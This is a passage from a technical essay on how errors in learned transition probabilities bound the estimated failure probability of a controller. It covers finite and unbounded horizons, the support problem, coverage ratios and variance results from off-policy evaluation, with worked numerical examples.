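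Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² visits, so the square in the lemma makes the number of visits grow with the fourth power of T/ε. For the bound H · e, the transition error only has to be below ε/H. Since that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits, the number of visits grows with the square of H/ε. A horizon ten times as long then needs 100 times as many visits, compared with 10,000 times as many under the lemma. The difference mattered little to Kearns and Singh, who wanted to show that a polynomial number of visits is enough. Lobel and Parr write that in 2003 Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on individual probabilities with one on whole rows, which is the form in use today.

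### The tight bound

The bound H · e exceeds 1 once H is larger than 1/e. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so this cannot be the best possible bound. Lobel and Parr attribute the problem to the recursive proof, which allows the model to misplace a further share e of all probability at every step, so that after enough steps the misplaced probability adds up to more than 1.

They avoid this by following the probability that the model places correctly. For each state, take the smaller of its two probabilities at step t, one in the true system and one in the learned model. The sum of these smaller values over all states is the overlap of the two distributions, and it equals one minus their total variation distance. At the start the overlap is 1. Consider the probability that both systems have placed in a state s. In the next step, both send at least min(P^π(s'|s), P̂^π(s'|s)) of it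 to s', and these minima add up to at least 1 − e over all s'. Each step therefore preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, and after H steps the overlap is at least (1−e)^H. If runs that enter U stay there, this gives

|v̂_H(s₀) − v_H(s₀)| ≤ 1 − (1−e)^H

One can picture two runs, one in each system, that start in the same state and share as much randomness as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − e. If they are still together after H steps, either both have failed or neither has. Their behavior after they separate doesn't matter, because the pair already counts as a disagreement.

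Lobel and Parr themselves were interested in discounted rewards. With known rewards between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

γe / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γe))

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the standard bound is 495, although the total discounted reward can never exceed 100. The new bound is 83. For undiscounted rewards over H steps, the new bound is the sum of 1 − (1−e)^t for t from 0 to H − 1, and the reachability bound has the same form as a single term of that sum.

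In formal verification, Bian and Abate (2017) had already proved a bound that covers reachability. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* shows that if two systems' transitions match to within e at every step, the probability of any event that the first k steps decide differs between them by at most 1 − (1−e)^k. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) restates this bound. Bian and Abate also interpret it as a guessing game in which an observer watches one run and has to say which of two equally likely systems produced it. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, no observer can be right more than 54.8% of the time.

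In a case study, they modelled the weather at a resort with a continuous humidity level, replaced the humidity with 1,000 discrete levels, and computed the probability of two consecutive days of rain within three days. The discrete model gave 0.3654 and the exact answer was 0.3658, an error of 0.0004. They stated a maximum error of 0.003, although their theorem about the grid supports only a bound of 0.006.

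Both papers use essentially the same example to prove that the bound is tight. A system has one safe state and one unsafe state. In the learned model, the safe state always leads back to itself, but in the true system it moves to the unsafe state with probability e at each step. The plug-in estimate of the failure probability is then zero for every horizon, while the true value is 1 − (1−e)^H. This equals the bound, so no bound that uses only e and H can be tighter.

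| Steps H | Tight bound, 1 − (1−e)^H | Linear bound, H · e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

The table uses e = 0.001. The two bounds are almost equal when H · e is small, and certifying a failure probability of a few per cent requires a small H · e anyway. The tight bound therefore reduces the data needed only slightly. Its main use is to show that the growth with H is real and not a weakness of the proof.

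The error bound also limits how much the engineer loses by using the learned model to choose a controller. Lobel and Parr point out that the best policy in the learned model is worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the error bound. The factor of two arises because the learned model may underestimate the chosen controller's failure probability by the full bound and overestimate a better controller's by the same amount. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, another controller could have a failure probability up to 19 percentage points lower than that of π.

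These results require e to cover every set of successors. Bian and Abate show that a weaker definition from the literature, which compares only the probabilities of entering whole groups of similar states, can fail. For example, in a series of 1,001 states, the probability of reaching the goal at the next step might rise from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001. Each state is similar to its neighbours, so the definition puts them all in one group. A state that leads to the start of the series then counts as similar to a state that leads to the end, even though a run from the first never reaches the goal and a run from the second is certain to reach it in two steps. An engineer who merges similar states to get more data for each row of transition probabilities could make this mistake.

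### How many visits a long horizon requires

The leaking state also shows how much data a guarantee can require. Suppose the logs contain n visits to the safe state and no failures, with n fixed in advance. The engineer wants to certify with 95% confidence that π fails in at most 1% of 1,000-step runs.

The tight bound requires 1 − (1−e)^1000 ≤ 0.01, so e must be at most about 0.00001. If e were larger, the probability of seeing no failure in n visits would be less than (1 − 0.00001)^n. For this to be 0.05 or lower, n must be at least about 300,000.

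The 300,000 visits are equivalent to 300 runs of 1,000 steps. Testing π directly would also take about 300 runs without a failure to certify a failure probability of at most 1%, so the learned model doesn't reduce the amount of experience needed for this system. Its advantage is that the visits can come from any controller that takes the same action in this state, and they don't have to occur in long runs.

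For a fixed target of 1%, the required number of visits grows in proportion to H, which is better than the square of H mentioned earlier. The growth is slower because the exact binomial limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the logs contain no failures. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer would need about 15 billion visits.

### When the error stops growing

In the leaking example, the learned model keeps every run in the safe state forever, so each additional step is another opportunity for an error. In the five-state example, runs end. The expected number of visits to y in the first H steps after a run enters it is

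1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(H−1) = (1 − 0.9^H) / 0.1

The expected number of visits to y is 6.5 for ten steps, 9.95 for fifty and 9.9997 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 10. If the transition error at y is 0.001, the bound weighted by visits therefore levels off at 0.01. At 1,000 steps, the tight bound in terms of e and H alone is 0.632, which is 63 times as large. The two results are consistent because the bound in terms of e and H must also hold for systems in which runs never end, while the expected number of visits takes into account that runs in this system do end.

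Runs may stay in y longer in the true system than in the learned model. If the true probability of staying were 0.901, the expected number of visits would approach 10.1. The engineer can still use the learned figure of 10, because the exact formula combines learned visits with true values, and the true values already account for the longer stays.

Extending the deadline from 100 steps to 1,000 adds almost nothing to the error bound for a controller whose runs normally end after a few dozen steps. But if a machine operates continuously, the expected visits always add up to the horizon H, so keeping the same guarantee over a longer period requires smaller transition errors.

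## Reachability without a time limit

The error bound in the five-state example levels off at long horizons because runs end. The same reasoning works without a deadline if H is replaced by the expected number of steps before a run's outcome is certain, which the engineer can compute from the learned model. But without a deadline, a tiny error in the probability of a rare transition can change the answer completely. If a transition is missing from the logs, the learned model can even give a failure probability of zero when the true probability is one.

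### The expected time to a decision

Call a state undecided if it lies outside the unsafe set U but a run can still get from it to U. All other states have a known failure probability, which is 1 inside U and 0 in states such as the goal, from which no run reaches U. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities P^π(s'|s) between undecided states. The entry of Q^t in row s and column s' is the probability that a run starting in s is in s' after t steps and still undecided. Adding these matrices over all t gives the expected number of visits to each state:

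I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

This is the geometric series with matrices instead of numbers. Multiplying the sum of the first n terms by I − Q gives I − Q^n, and Q^n shrinks to zero because a run from any undecided state has some chance of reaching U.

In the example, π visits two undecided states, the start and y. With the states in that order, the rows of Q are (0, 1) and (0, 0.9), and the rows of (I − Q)⁻¹ are (1, 10) and (0, 10). A run therefore spends an average of one step in the start state and ten in y, so its expected decision time is 11 steps. Each step in y leads directly to the unsafe state with probability 0.002, so the failure probability is 10 × 0.002, or 2%, as before.

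Adding and subtracting the same term as in the finite-horizon proof gives

v̂(s₀) − v(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} N̂(s,a) · Σ_s' [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] · v(s')

where v and v̂ are now the probabilities of ever reaching U, and N̂(s,a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in s before the learned model decides the run. It follows that

|v̂(s₀) − v(s₀)| ≤ Σ_{s,a} N̂(s,a) · e(s,a) ≤ T̂ · e

where T̂ is the expected decision time in the learned model and e is the largest transition error. The derivation has one condition that the finite-horizon version did not need. If the learned model can never reach U from some state, the true system must not be able to reach U from it either.

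With the limit of 0.052 on the transition error at y, the bound on eventual failure is 2% + 10 × 0.052, or 54%, compared with 33% for ten steps. Much of the increase comes from uncertainty about how long runs stay in y, which has no effect on whether they eventually fail. If a run leaves y for the unsafe state with probability p_U per step and for the goal with probability p_G, it eventually fails with probability

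p_U / (p_U + p_G)

The probability of staying no longer appears, so it is enough to count only the departures from y. When the permitted error of 0.05 is split equally between x and y, the exact binomial upper limit on the eventual failure probability is 7.9%.

### Small errors in rare exits

The ratio also shows why a long decision time is dangerous. Consider a state from which a run moves to the unsafe state with probability τ, moves to the goal with probability τ, and otherwise stays. By symmetry, half of all runs fail. Suppose the learned model puts η/2 too little probability on the unsafe state and η/2 too much on the goal, so that the L1 error of the row is η. The plug-in estimate is then

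(τ − η/2) / (2τ) = 1/2 − η/(4τ)

The error in the failure probability is η/(4τ), which approaches one half as η approaches 2τ. The error can be this large however small η is, if τ is small too. For example, when τ = 0.0001 and η = 0.00018, every learned transition probability is correct to within 0.00009, but the learned model predicts failure in 5% of runs when the true figure is 50%.

The bound based on the decision time is exact in this case. A run stays undecided for 1/(2τ), or 5,000, steps on average, the transition error is 0.00009, and their product is 0.45. For any one system, the error in the failure probability goes to zero as the transition errors do. But no level of accuracy is good enough for all systems, even if the learned model has exactly the right set of possible transitions.

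### The conditioning number

One way to measure this sensitivity is to ask how likely a run is to become decided within a given number of steps. For a number of steps ℓ, let Cond be the smallest probability, over all undecided starting states, that a run leaves the undecided set within ℓ steps. The standard definition takes the smallest ℓ for which this probability is above zero. If each row of the learned model has an L1 error of at most η and both models have the same possible transitions, then

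|v̂(s₀) − v(s₀)| ≤ ℓη / Cond

To prove this, let E(t) be the largest error, over all undecided starting states, in the probability of reaching U within t steps. Over the first ℓ steps, the finite-horizon argument limits the error to ℓη. After those steps, a run is still undecided with probability at most 1 − Cond, and only undecided runs can contribute any further error. Therefore

E(t) ≤ ℓη + (1 − Cond) · E(t − ℓ)

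Applying this inequality repeatedly gives a geometric series, which adds up to at most ℓη/Cond.

In the three-state system, ℓ is 1 and Cond is 2τ, so the bound is η/(2τ), twice the actual error. The factor of 2 disappears if the proof uses the total variation distance instead.

The ratio ℓ/Cond is an upper bound on the expected decision time, because each block of ℓ steps decides an undecided run with probability at least Cond. In the five-state example, a run can't leave the undecided set from the start state in one step, so ℓ is 2. Cond is 0.1, so the ratio is 20, but the expected decision time is only 11.

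The gap can be far larger. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a line of positions from 0 to 200 and moves left or right with equal probability, where 0 is unsafe and 200 is the goal. The expected decision time is 100 × 100, or 10,000 steps. The smallest usable ℓ is 100, and the probability of a decision within 100 steps from the middle is 2⁻⁹⁹, so ℓ/Cond is about 6 × 10³¹. But the proof works for any ℓ. With ℓ = 20,000, at least half of all runs are decided, and the ratio is at most 40,000. An engineer who can invert I − Q̂ has little reason to use the conditioning number for a single controller and unsafe set.

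### Computing the number on a learned chain

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses the conditioning number in a safety monitor for household agents controlled by a language model and for self-driving software. The monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain over these descriptions from recorded runs, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe under the chain falls below a threshold.

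The true chain is unknown, so Wang and colleagues compute the number, which they call B, on the learned chain. They can do this because the bound still holds when the two chains are swapped, as long as both have the same possible transitions. To keep allowed but unobserved transitions in the learned chain, they add 1 to the count of every transition that their rules for the domain permit, a method called Laplace smoothing.

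B was between 1 and 481 for the household agents and between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for driving. In the driving data, the probability of staying in the same state exceeds 99.9%, and transitions between states have probabilities below 10⁻⁵. The data required grows with the square of B. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household agents would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues consider the requirement impractical for driving and instead use unsmoothed frequencies with a guarantee for only one property. This guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

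The experiments used 30 runs per scenario in both domains, which the paper acknowledges is too few to certify anything. They therefore provide evidence that the warnings are useful, but not that the predicted probabilities are accurate. The proof also has a gap. It multiplies B by the largest error in any single transition probability, but the bound needs the error of a whole row, which can be several times larger when the row has many successors.

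Part of the difficulty with driving may come from how often the monitor records a state. It does so in every control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second, so most recorded transitions lead back to the same state. When estimating the probability of eventual failure, counting only transitions to a different state would remove these repetitions, as it did at y.

Smoothing prevents false zeros, but the probabilities it fills in are not evidence of the true ones. Suppose a run stays in a state on all 1,000 recorded visits, and the engineer knows that it could also move to the goal or to the unsafe state. Laplace smoothing gives each of these exits a probability of 1/1,003. The learned model then predicts that 50% of runs from this state eventually fail, only because smoothing added the same number to both exit counts.

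The error bound does reveal the problem. The data are compatible with an unsafe-exit probability of up to 0.003, which is 0.002 more than the learned value, and a run in the learned model visits the state about 500 times. Multiplying 0.002 by 500 gives an error bound of 1, which doesn't exclude any reachability probability. If the data contained 100,000 visits and still no exit, the possible transition error would be about 100 times smaller, but a run in the learned model would stay in the state about 100 times as long, so the bound would again be about 1.

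### Transitions that the logs do not contain

The support is the set of transitions with a probability above zero. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the support and has a log of a million visits to a safe state, all of which led back to that state. In the learned model, the failure probability is zero for every horizon. But if the true probability of moving to the unsafe state is 10⁻⁸ per step, 99% of logs of this length would contain no failure, and a run that continues forever is certain to fail.

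This rules out any useful guarantee for an unlimited run. A method might report an upper bound below 1 whenever n visits to the state produce no failure. If the true probability of failure per step is 0.01/n, this happens about 99% of the time, and the bound is then wrong because the probability of eventual failure is 1. The only valid upper bound is therefore 1, however large n is. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, by contrast, about 300,000 visits without a failure were enough to certify a failure probability of at most 1%.

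Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives essentially the same system as a counterexample. As the true probability of leaving the safe state goes to zero, the true transition probabilities converge to those of the learned model, but the probability of eventual failure remains 1 in the true system and 0 in the learned model. Chatterjee also proves that such jumps cannot occur when the support stays the same, because the reachability probabilities then converge along with the transition probabilities.

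Knowledge of the support has to come from outside the logs. Chatterjee argues that designers often have it, because they know which variables a system can update in each state even if they don't know how often it does so. For example, an interlock that physically prevents a door from opening while a machine is moving rules out that transition, but a long log in which the door never opened does not.

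A known lower limit on all positive transition probabilities can serve the same purpose. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of missing a particular one in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Ashok and colleagues therefore require

n ≥ ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min)

trials of each action in a group of states before they conclude that a run cannot leave the group. With δ_T = 0.0083, as in the example, and p_min = 0.001, this takes about 4,800 trials. If the engineer didn't already know the successors of y, the 1,000 transitions in the logs would rule out a further successor with a probability of 0.0048 or more, but not one with a probability of 0.001.

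In their experiments, more information about the support led to much narrower intervals for the reachability probability. They ran their algorithm for half an hour on each of 16 combinations of model and property. When it was given the number of successors of each action, the interval was narrower than 0.01 in 15 cases. When it was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in six cases and still ran from 0 to 1 in five. For a model of a wireless network protocol, the algorithm returned exactly 1 with the extra information and an interval from 0.13 to 1 without it.

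Even so, knowing the number of successors doesn't always give a narrow interval. For one chain with only 41 states and a true probability of 0.7, the algorithm's interval after half an hour was 0.11 to 0.99, probably because runs in that chain take very long to reach an outcome.

If a machine runs indefinitely and its chance of failure at each step is at least some fixed positive number, it eventually fails with probability 1 under every controller. The probability of eventual failure therefore can't distinguish between controllers, but an engineer can still compare them by their probability of failure within a year or by their mean time to failure.

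### Bounds on relative errors

For models with the same support, Chatterjee gives a bound that contains neither a horizon nor a decision time. Compare each positive transition probability in one model with its counterpart in the other, divide the larger by the smaller, and let 1 + ε be the largest of these ratios. For Markov chains with |S| states, the difference in any reachability probability is then at most

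(1 + ε)^(2|S|) − 1

The same bound holds for the best achievable probability in an MDP and for two-player games. It applies to parity objectives, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes reachability.

The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell that expresses the probability of leaving a set of states through a particular exit as a fraction. The numerator and denominator are sums of products, and each product contains at most one transition probability per state. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + ε, each sum changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε)^|S|, so the fraction changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε)^(2|S|). At y, the formula is p_U / (p_U + p_G). The probabilities of staying don't appear, so the length of the stay doesn't affect the bound.

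On the line of 201 positions, this bound is much tighter than the one based on the decision time. Suppose the learned model has the walker moving left with probability 0.5, when the true probability is 0.5001. The decision-time bound is 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The relative error is 0.0002, so Chatterjee's bound is about 0.084. The actual error in the reachability probability is 0.01. The decision time grows with the square of the line's length, whereas the exponent in Chatterjee's bound grows linearly.

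Chatterjee converts an absolute error to a relative one by dividing the largest absolute difference by the smallest positive probability in one of the models. Strictly, the divisor should be the smallest positive probability across both models. If a probability is 0.002 in one model and 0.001 in the other, the ratio is 2 and ε is 1, but dividing the difference by 0.002 gives only 0.5. Small probabilities make the bound demanding, because an absolute error of 0.001 is a relative error of only 0.2% for a probability of 0.5 but 50% for a probability of 0.002.

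Estimating a transition probability with a small relative error requires many observations of that transition. The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this is about 1/√(np) for a rare transition, where np is the expected number of occurrences. Estimating a small probability to within 10% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 400 occurrences, however rare the transition is. At y, 400 failures would take about 200,000 transitions, but the logs contain 1,000. With only two failures in the logs, the exact binomial upper limit is almost five times the observed frequency.

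Chatterjee's bound as stated requires far more precision than 10%. With five states the exponent is 10, so bounding the error in the failure probability by 0.01 requires every transition probability to be correct to within about 0.1%. Estimating the unsafe transition from y that precisely would take nearly four million observed failures.

The proof also bounds the ratio of the two failure probabilities, which is more useful than bounding their difference when failure is rare. In the example, only the row at y is uncertain for π, so the ratio is at most (1 + ε)². If all the relative errors are within 10% and the plug-in estimate is 2%, the true failure probability is at most 2.42%.

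### Cutting the run short

Another approach is to set a deadline so long that almost every run is decided before it, and then apply a finite-horizon bound. Ashok and colleagues do this to prove that their algorithm can reach any desired precision. They assign half of the permitted error to runs that reach the target only after the deadline, and the other half to errors in the estimated probabilities.

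Their proof requires only that a suitable deadline exists, but we can calculate how long it may have to be. Suppose there are ten states and every positive transition probability is at least 0.1. From any undecided state, some path leads to a decision within ten steps and has probability at least 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. An undecided run therefore has at least that probability of being decided in each block of ten steps. If the total permitted error is 0.01, at most 0.005 of the runs may still be undecided at the deadline. This takes ln(200) × 10¹⁰ blocks, or about 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

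The other half of the permitted error then cannot be met in practice. Over a horizon of 5 × 10¹¹ steps, the transition error must be about 10⁻¹⁴ to satisfy the bound H · e, and guaranteeing this with Hoeffding's inequality would take on the order of 10²⁸ visits to each state-action pair. Ashok and colleagues use an even cruder bound for this part, with a factor that grows exponentially with the deadline, and they describe the resulting number of simulations as infeasible.

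Some systems do take this long. If a run has to succeed ten times in a row, with probability 0.1 each time, and restarts after every failure, its expected decision time is about 11 billion steps. But calculating a deadline from only the number of states and the smallest probability means treating every system like this one. For the five-state example, where the smallest probability is 0.002, the deadline would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ steps.

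The learned model gives an expected decision time of 11 steps for π. Based on the logs, the probability of staying in y is at most 0.952, so a run stays there for at most 21 steps on average. After about 110 steps, fewer than 0.5% of runs are still undecided. An engineer who prefers a deadline can therefore add 0.005 to the finite-horizon bound for 110 steps to get a valid bound on eventual failure.

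## Which states carry the error when the controller changes

The logs contain 100,000 transitions from x and y, but the error bound on π's eventual failure probability is still 0.52. Of those transitions, 99,000 start in x, which π never enters, so they don't help estimate π's failure probability. An error in one row of the learned model matters in proportion to how often π uses that row, and its likely size depends on how often β used the row.

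### The contribution of each state-action pair

The bound is the sum of N^π(s,a) · e(s,a) over all state-action pairs. In the example, π makes the same number of visits in the learned model and in the true system, so N^π can stand for both. The upper limit on e(s,a) has the form c/√n(s,a), with c = 1.655 in the example. Over K episodes, β takes action a in state s about K · N^β(s,a) times. The contribution of a pair is therefore about

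c · N^π(s,a) / √(K · N^β(s,a))

| Controller | Visits to x | Contribution of x | Visits to y | Contribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b (π) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.52 |
| Always a | 10 | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |
| Logging policy (β) | 9.9 | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The whole bound for π comes from y. The controller that always takes a spends as long in x as π spends in y, but its bound is a tenth as large because the logs contain 99 times as many visits to x as to y. The limit on the transition error is ten times higher at y than at x, but β visits y so rarely that y adds only 0.005 to its bound.

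The coverage ratio C(s,a) is N^π(s,a) divided by N^β(s,a). At y it is 10/0.1, or 100. The contribution of a pair can also be written as

c · √( C(s,a) · N^π(s,a) / K )

so a high coverage ratio does little harm if π seldom visits the pair. A transition error can't exceed 1 either, which means that no pair ever contributes more than N^π(s,a), even if it never occurs in the logs.

A pair contributes a lot only if the logs contain few visits to it, π visits it often, and its possible next states have very different failure probabilities. The third condition comes from the exact error formula, which multiplies each transition error in the pair's row by the failure probability of the corresponding next state. The errors in a row add up to zero, so the pair contributes nothing if all its next states are equally likely to lead to failure. In general, each visit contributes at most the row's transition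 error times the gap between the highest and lowest failure probabilities among the next states.

Suppose that b led to y with some unknown probability and otherwise to x. After 100 uses of b, the engineer would know this probability only to within about 0.17. But a run fails with probability 2% from y and 5% from x, so the error would change the failure probability of π by at most 0.17 × 0.03, or about half a percentage point. At y, the next states include both the goal and the unsafe state, whose failure probabilities differ by 1.

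### States that both controllers seldom visit

Suppose π enters a state z in one run out of 1,000 and β never entered it. The coverage ratio at z is then infinite, but the engineer can count every run that enters z as a failure, which raises the bound by at most 0.1 percentage points. The learned model may also be wrong about how often π enters z, but that error comes from the rows that lead to z, which the logs may cover well.

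Whether a rare state needs data also depends on the question being asked. A machine with three components of each of three kinds, which fail and are repaired, has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states if only the number of failed components of each kind matters. If each component is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all nine are down at once only 10⁻¹⁸ of the time, so no realistic log will contain that state.

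To bound the chance that all nine components fail before the machine next returns to full working order, an engineer needs no visits to the state where all nine have failed, because the question is settled once a run gets there. Learning how the machine behaves after that would take many visits to the state. The states with seven or eight failed components are nearly as rare, and their transition probabilities do affect the answer. But these states can't contribute more to it than the expected number of visits to them, which the engineer can bound using the transition probabilities for common states.

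### The variance for a controller fixed in advance

The contribution of 0.52 at y is the worst case, in which the row error is as large as the confidence limit allows and moves probability in the most harmful direction. If the engineer fixed the controller before seeing the logs, we can instead ask how much the plug-in estimate typically varies from one set of logs to another.

For each pair, let σ²(s,a) be the variance of the failure probability v(s') when s' is drawn from P(·|s,a). In the exact error formula, the term for one visit to the pair is

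Σ_s' [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] · v(s')

This is the average of v(s') over the n(s,a) logged transitions minus its expected value, so its variance is about σ²(s,a)/n(s,a). The errors of different rows are uncorrelated to a first approximation, and their variances add:

Var(p̂^π) ≈ Σ_{s,a} N^π(s,a)² · σ²(s,a) / n(s,a)

At y, the next state has a failure probability of 0.02 with probability 0.9, of 0 with probability 0.098 and of 1 with probability 0.002. This failure probability has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.00196. With 10 expected visits and 1,000 logged transitions, the variance of the estimate is 10² × 0.00196/1,000, or 0.000196. The standard deviation is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

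This is 37 times smaller than the contribution of 0.52. The safety margin accounts for a factor of about 3.3, since the confidence limit allows for errors of 3.3 standard deviations in the worst case. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality for rare failures.

Yin and Wang (2020) give a formula of this kind in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate separate transition probabilities for every time step, so their sum runs over steps as well as pairs. They also show that, as the number of episodes grows, the variance matches the Cramér-Rao lower bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. So, to a first approximation, no other method could get a more precise estimate from the same logs without additional assumptions.

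### When the new controller is the old one

The variance formula becomes very simple if π and β are the same and the choice of action involves no chance. Imagine someone who watches a run and updates its failure probability after every step. The probability starts at p and ends at 1 if the run fails or at 0 if it doesn't. The expected change at each step is zero whatever happened before, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the final value, which is p(1−p). The change after taking action a in state s has variance σ²(s,a), and therefore

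Σ_{s,a} N^π(s,a) · σ²(s,a) = p(1−p)

At y, for example, 10 × 0.00196 = 0.0196 = 0.02 × 0.98. Yin and Wang prove a general version for accumulated rewards by repeatedly applying the law of total variance. They find it somewhat surprising that a sum of H terms, each possibly of order H², is no larger than H².

If π = β, then n(s,a) is about K · N^π(s,a), and one factor of N^π cancels from the variance formula. What remains is

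Var(p̂^π) ≈ p(1−p) / K

This is exactly the variance of the observed failure frequency in K independent runs. Neither the length of the runs nor the number of states appears in it.

The two variances agree because the two estimates are the same number. To see this, suppose that all K logged runs start in s₀ and continue until their outcome is certain. A run can be in an undecided state s' only because it started there or because it arrived from another state. Let n(s) be the total number of logged visits to s. Then

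n(s') = K · [s' = s₀] + Σ_s n(s) · P̂(s'|s)

where the bracket is 1 if s' is the start state and 0 otherwise. Dividing by K gives the equation for the expected visits in the learned model, so those expected visits are simply n(s)/K. The learned failure probability is the sum over all undecided states of the expected visits times the probability of moving directly to the unsafe set. Since n(s) · P̂(U|s) is the number of logged transitions from s into U, the sum equals the number of observed failures divided by K.

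A learned model therefore estimates the logging policy's own failure probability as accurately as counting does if the logs contain complete runs and β makes no random choices. This holds even though the model has to estimate every transition probability separately, because errors in different rows offset each other. A bound that adds up the largest possible error in each row can't account for this. With a deadline, the two estimates agree only if the model has separate transition probabilities for every step. Pooling the steps instead can give a more precise estimate than counting.

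If β chooses actions at random, the plug-in estimate can be more accurate than counting even without a deadline. Suppose β tosses a fair coin between an action that always fails and one that never does. In 100 runs, the observed failure frequency will typically be off by about five percentage points. The engineer knows the coin is fair, so once the logs contain both actions, the plug-in estimate is exactly 50%. The plug-in estimate avoids the part of p(1−p) that comes from the random choice of action, which is a separate term in Yin and Wang's version of the variance identity. For a policy that chooses at random, the first-order variance is therefore at most p(1−p)/K.

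### Coverage as a reduction in sample size

When π and β differ, n(s,a) is about K · N^π(s,a)/C(s,a). The variance formula becomes

Var(p̂^π) ≈ (1/K) · Σ_{s,a} C(s,a) · N^π(s,a) · σ²(s,a)

Without the coverage ratios, the sum would be at most p(1−p). If no pair that π uses has a coverage ratio above C, the variance is therefore at most

C · p(1−p) / K

K logged episodes are at least as informative as K/C runs of π. In the example, C is 100, so the 10,000 episodes are as informative as 100 runs of π. The logs also contain 100 episodes in which β took b. The formula gives 100 × 0.0196/10,000 = 0.000196, as before.

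The largest coverage ratio can exaggerate the loss. If π makes no random choices, the variance is p(1−p)/K times a weighted average of the coverage ratios, where each pair's weight is its share of the variance in the run's outcome. A pair with a ratio of 1,000 that accounts for 1% of the outcome's variance adds 10 to this average. An action whose next state is certain adds nothing, whatever its ratio. For example, b in the start state also has a coverage ratio of 100, but its weight is zero because it always leads to y.

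### Three rates of growth with the horizon

The formulas above resolve what looks like a contradiction between a bound that grows with H and a variance that doesn't. Suppose a run stays in one safe state except for a small chance of failure at each step, and both controllers take the same action there. With a fixed number of logged transitions n, the error bound for H steps is H · c/√n, which is proportional to H. With a fixed number of logged runs K, each of length H, the logs contain about K · H transitions, and the bound is

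H · c / √(K · H) = c · √(H/K)

Longer runs contain more opportunities for error but also provide more data about the state. The table uses a 95% confidence level and one unknown probability, for which c is 1.36.

| Steps H | Bound with a million transitions | Bound with 10,000 runs | Two standard deviations with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.043 | at most 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 | at most 0.01 |
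| 1,000 | 1.36 | 0.43 | at most 0.01 |

The last column is constant because p(1−p) is never above 0.25. The bounds allow for a large effect at every step, but a run has only one outcome, so its H steps can't all be decisive. If the number of transitions were fixed, the standard deviation would also grow with H, because the same data would contain fewer complete runs.

Yin and Wang tested this on a two-state system, holding the number of logged episodes at 1,024 while they increased the horizon H. The error of their plug-in estimate, as a share of the true value, stayed flat for long horizons. The error of an earlier method, which reweights transitions by the ratio of action probabilities, grew roughly with √H. However, the chance of leaving the initial state in their system shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so the two policies visit the states in similar proportions at every horizon. In other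 systems the coverage ratio can grow exponentially with H, so the variance can still grow with the horizon even if H does not appear explicitly in its formula.

Yin and Wang also compare their result with what the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh implies. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, collected with a policy that visits all state-action pairs about equally often, the lemma with standard confidence intervals gives an error of the order of √(H⁴S³A/K). Yin and Wang obtain √(H²SA/K), which is smaller by a factor of HS, or 2,000 for 20 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total reward in their setting can be as large as H, and dividing their error by this maximum gives √(SA/K), which has no factor of H.

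A variance isn't yet a guarantee for a finite set of logs. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide one for systems whose transition probabilities don't change over time and whose total reward is at most 1, which includes reachability. Their error bound for the plug-in estimate is of the order of

√( 1 / (K · d_m) )

up to logarithmic factors, where d_m is the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair. They report that the remaining terms in the bound don't grow polynomially with the horizon or the number of states either, and that the bound matches the best possible one up to logarithms.

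Unlike p(1−p)/K, the bound of Ren and colleagues doesn't shrink when failure is rare. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, 2025) presents "second-order" bounds that do depend on the variance of a policy's total reward. These bounds don't grow polynomially with the horizon, and they apply to model-based learning from either fixed logs or new experience. A failure probability of 2% gives a variance of 0.0196, about 13 times smaller than the maximum of 0.25.

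### What the variance formula leaves out

The variance formula is a first-order approximation. It accounts for the error in each row but not for how those errors also distort the estimated number of visits. The product of these two errors becomes negligible with enough data, but the amount needed can be very large when coverage is poor.

Yin and Wang's theorem explicitly bounds the higher-order terms. Among other conditions, it requires the number of episodes to exceed 4H times the largest ratio of action probabilities, times the largest ratio of state probabilities at any one step. Both ratios are 100 in the example, so a ten-step run requires more than 400,000 episodes, and the engineer has 10,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The estimate of eventual failure here is the failure frequency among the runs through y, so the standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points is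 about right.

However, with only two failures, the upper limit of a confidence interval computed from the standard deviation and a normal distribution is too low, as it was for the single transition from y. For 100 runs through y, the upper limit of this 95% interval would be 4.7%, while the exact binomial upper limit is 7.0%.

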